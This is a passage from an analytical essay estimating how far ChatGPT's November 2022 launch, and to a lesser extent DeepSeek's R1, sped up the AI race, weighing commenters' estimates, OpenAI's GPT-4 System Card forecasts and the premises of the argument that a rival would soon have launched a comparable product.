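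People who cite the bottom row as evidence about ChatGPT's launch exaggerate the launch's effect. It is also a mistake to conclude from the smallest figures that OpenAI hardly affected the race.

### Whether a head start grows

The commenter who wrote about Anthropic also argued that if a product comes out N months early, powerful AI arrives at least N months early. An early success brings in investment, talent and orders for chips, and better AI then helps researchers build its successors.

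Whether he is right depends on how much of each release's head start carries over to the next. Suppose a company launches a chatbot 100 days early. If half of the head start carries over each time, the next release is 50 days early, the one after that is 25 days early, and the gain eventually almost disappears. If all of it carries over, every later release is 100 days early. The head start grows only if more than 100% carries over. At 120%, for example, the next release is 120 days early and the one after that is 144 days early.

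In the same discussion, another participant gave reasons to expect much less than 100%. Investors respond partly to what models can do, and GPT-4 would have been just as impressive without ChatGPT before it. The established developers already had enough money to work at nearly full speed in the months between the two launches. He also said that politicians would have become interested in AI later, so some of the time gained by waiting would not have been available for regulation. He argued that bringing several events forward by three months can't bring the final result forward by more than three months. That is true if the events are otherwise unchanged, but not if the early success leads investors to provide more money than they ever would have otherwise.

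The commenter behind the estimate of three to seven years described two deliberately simplified worlds. In one, AGI arrives when computing power becomes cheap enough, so an early chatbot doesn't change the date. In the other, researchers need a series of new ideas, and finding one early brings the rest forward. He thought reality was closer to the second. Since then, computing power has proved a serious constraint, and Google had to wait for chips before it could launch Gemini. But demand for chatbots also led companies to order more chips, so the growth of computing power doesn't follow a fixed timetable either.

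Christiano thought slowing progress would also have a drawback, because if people underestimate AI for longer, spending will be lower at first but rise more abruptly once they realise their mistake. He expected this to cancel most of the benefit of delay, though he was writing about RLHF research in general, not a single launch. His argument is weaker over a few months, because companies can't quickly make up for data centres and chips they didn't order.

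ChatGPT came out 104 days before GPT-4, and the estimates can be roughly compared as shares of that head start. Christiano's one to four weeks implies that 7% to 27% of it carried over to AGI, and Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks implies 54% to 108%. Training compute stayed on its earlier trend after ChatGPT, which fits the lower range better, but the data are too imprecise to rule out a speed-up of several weeks.

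### OpenAI's own forecasts

OpenAI looked into the same problem before it released GPT-4. The *GPT-4 System Card*, its 2023 safety report on the model, used the term "acceleration risk" for three dangers of a race: lower safety standards, the spread of bad norms, and an earlier arrival of advanced AI. OpenAI recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions and asked them how changes to the launch, such as a different date, different publicity or a different way of selling the model, would affect concrete signs of acceleration.

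The forecasters expected less acceleration if OpenAI waited another six months to release GPT-4, or if it publicised the release more quietly than it had GPT-3's. OpenAI did not publish the size of these effects, the number of forecasters or the signs they considered. The forecasts support the claim that launches speed up competitors, but they can't show whether ChatGPT sped them up by one week or sixteen.

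OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, four days after its last internal round of adversarial testing, and gave no reason for rejecting the extra six-month delay. It did say that recent launches had shown the limits of quiet publicity, especially for new abilities that anyone can easily try. ChatGPT's quiet launch is the obvious example.

By then, a delay might have achieved less than the forecasters expected. Microsoft had presented its Bing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, five weeks before the model's official launch, so competitors could already see some of what GPT-4 could do. A real test of the advice would have required Microsoft to wait as well. OpenAI did keep most of GPT-4's technical details secret, which made the model harder to copy.

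OpenAI also wrote that acceleration risk was one reason it spent six months on safety research and testing before launching GPT-4. People who quoted this passage soon after the release gave the figure as eight months. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022, six and a half to seven and a half months before the launch, which is between the current figure and the earlier one. OpenAI added in a footnote that some safety work began on earlier versions of the model, which could justify the longer figure.

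Neither figure measures how long OpenAI waited in order to slow the race. The company needed much of that time to make GPT-4 usable and reduce its harmful answers, and might have taken as long without any competitors. During those months it also launched ChatGPT, whose effect on competitors was too large for any quiet handling of GPT-4 to offset.

### The four premises of replaceability

A company that wants to show that its launch made little difference needs more than a competitor with similar technology. The replaceability argument depends on four premises:

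- A rival was able to release something comparable.
- It was willing to do so.
- It would have done so soon.
- Its launch would have had similar effects.

If each of the four premises independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be 0.8⁴, or 41%. The premises are related, since a company that is able and willing to launch will often do so soon. But the calculation still supports the commenter on Anthropic, who distrusted such arguments because they require too much certainty about what would have happened.

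Even if all four premises are true, the launch still has an effect until the replacement arrives. When someone argued that Christiano's work on RLHF had made no difference if others would have developed it anyway, he replied that "doing things sooner matters a lot", and that most contributions to science and engineering matter mainly in this way.

Every company in a race could also use this argument to excuse itself. If two companies were each about to launch a chatbot, either could truthfully claim that its own launch changed little, even though the two launches together started the race. Conversely, if a company couldn't have succeeded without both of its founders, each can claim responsibility for all of its success, as another commenter on Christiano's post pointed out. The differences that individual launches made therefore can't be treated as shares of the total, because they need not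 add up to 100%.

### Testing the premises on ChatGPT

Google, DeepMind and Anthropic had built chatbots too (LaMDA, Sparrow and Claude), but Habryka doubted that many companies could have matched ChatGPT, because among developers focused on capabilities, only OpenAI and Anthropic had set up RLHF. He later pointed to Bing's chatbot, which OpenAI and Microsoft had apparently trained without RLHF. It behaved so badly that he considered it commercially useless.

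Christiano thought that ordinary training on good sample conversations would have worked nearly as well as RLHF, and others blamed Bing's behaviour on poor training. RLHF alone can't explain ChatGPT's success, because OpenAI had also used it for text-davinci-003, released two days earlier, and the public hardly noticed that model. Much of ChatGPT's success came from its free, simple chat window, which any of these companies could have built.

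A bigger problem for the argument is that other companies may not have been willing to do the same. Anthropic had decided not to release Claude, and Google's slides from December 2022 suggest that it was preparing another restricted test. The journalist Karen Hao reports that after GPT-3, Google's Jeff Dean urged the company to pool its computing power for one giant model, but its leaders followed his advice only after ChatGPT. If so, Google was able to compete long before it was willing to commit the computing power.

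The best candidates to replace ChatGPT were Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which came out 69 days later, and OpenAI's own GPT-4, which came out 104 days after ChatGPT. The November launch was therefore easy to replace. That doesn't mean OpenAI was easy to replace, because without it Microsoft would have had no GPT-4 to use, and the next candidate would have been Google or Anthropic.

One commenter guessed in 2023 that Google and others were only about six months from their own releases. Six months after ChatGPT's launch was the end of May 2023, ten weeks after Google opened Bard. That is later than Pichai's "a few months" if he was counting from November 2022. The commenter gave no evidence, but the date is compatible with the Google plans shown in the slides.

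A later launch might also have had different effects. The same commenter suggested that ChatGPT, Bing and GPT-4 alarmed people because they followed one another so quickly, and that the public might hardly have noticed a slower series of releases. A competitor's board might have reacted less too. But if the first popular chatbot had been based on GPT-4, it would have been much more capable than ChatGPT was in November, so it could have shocked people more.

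### Testing them on R1

As a technical achievement, R1 was easier to replace than ChatGPT. Moonshot AI released a comparable reasoning model the same day, and OpenAI's o3-mini was due at the end of the month.

R1's openness was harder to replace, because no other developer had published the weights of a comparable reasoning model. Alibaba might well have released one after its smaller QwQ, but its plans at the time are not public.

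The weakest premise is that a similar release from another developer would have had similar effects. Competitors and investors could have drawn many of the same conclusions from earlier models that showed their reasoning, or from the training cost that DeepSeek published in December, but they mostly didn't.

R1 was therefore replaceable as a contribution to the frontier, but not as an open model that millions of people noticed. OpenAI's reaction fits this, since it changed its policies on openness but brought o3-mini forward by at most a week. Even if its later models also came out a full week earlier, the effect would be smaller than most estimates for ChatGPT. R1's published method may have saved other developers more time, but nobody can say how much without knowing how close they were to finding it themselves.

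### When a rival is nearly ready

Both sides in this debate cite the fact that Google already had a chatbot. Defenders of OpenAI take it as evidence that Google would soon have launched one anyway. Critics reply that Google could respond quickly only because it had one, so ChatGPT's launch triggered a release that Google had been holding back. Having a chatbot ready can make a company both more likely to launch one unprompted and faster to react when a competitor launches first.

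We can resolve this by separating when the rival would have launched without prompting from how soon it could launch once prompted. A nearly finished product guarantees only that the rival could launch soon after being prompted.

Suppose company A planned to launch a chatbot on day 100 but launches it on day 0 instead. Company B needs 60 days to launch its own once it sees A's. If A had kept to its plan, B would have launched on its own planned date or on day 160, whichever came first. The table shows how many days sooner the public gets its first chatbot, which is the time A saves directly, and how many days sooner B launches.

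| B's own plan | First chatbot if A waits | Time A saves directly | B's launch if A waits | B's launch if A goes early | Time B saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch on day 30 | Day 30, from B | 30 days | Day 30 | Day 30 | 0 days |
| Launch on day 120 | Day 100, from A | 100 days | Day 120 | Day 60 | 60 days |
| No plan to launch | Day 100, from A | 100 days | Day 160 | Day 60 | 100 days |

B is equally ready in every row, but A's early launch brings B's release forward by anywhere from 0 to 100 days, depending on B's own plan. Being more ready can even increase this speed-up. If B needed only 20 days to respond, its release would move forward by 100 days in the middle row instead of 60. So a finished product in a competitor's laboratory supports the replaceability argument only if there is also evidence that the competitor was going to release it.

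Adding the two savings would overstate the speed-up. In the bottom row, A and B each launch 100 days early, but AI as a whole is not 200 days ahead, because the companies gain the time in parallel. B's early launch speeds up the frontier further only if B overtakes A or makes A work faster on its next model.

ChatGPT directly sped up the arrival of a popular chatbot by 69 days if Bing would otherwise have been the first, or by 104 days if the public would have waited for GPT-4. It also sped up Google's launch by 69 days if Google had no earlier plan of its own and would have responded to Bing as quickly as it did to ChatGPT. If Google was already planning to launch four months after November, the speed-up was only nine days. Google's schedule from the autumn of 2022 would help more in choosing between these estimates than any further evidence about how good LaMDA was.

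The direct saving was 10 to 15 weeks, but how much of it carried over to later models is the most uncertain part. It probably didn't all last, because of the wait for chips and because GPT-4 arrived soon afterwards. If a quarter to a half did, ChatGPT's November launch brought later AI forward by about 2.5 to 7.5 weeks. That range overlaps with Christiano's estimate and is just below Habryka's. A speed-up of several months would be plausible only if ChatGPT attracted money or competitors that Bing and GPT-4 would not have attracted soon afterwards, and the public evidence doesn't show that it did.
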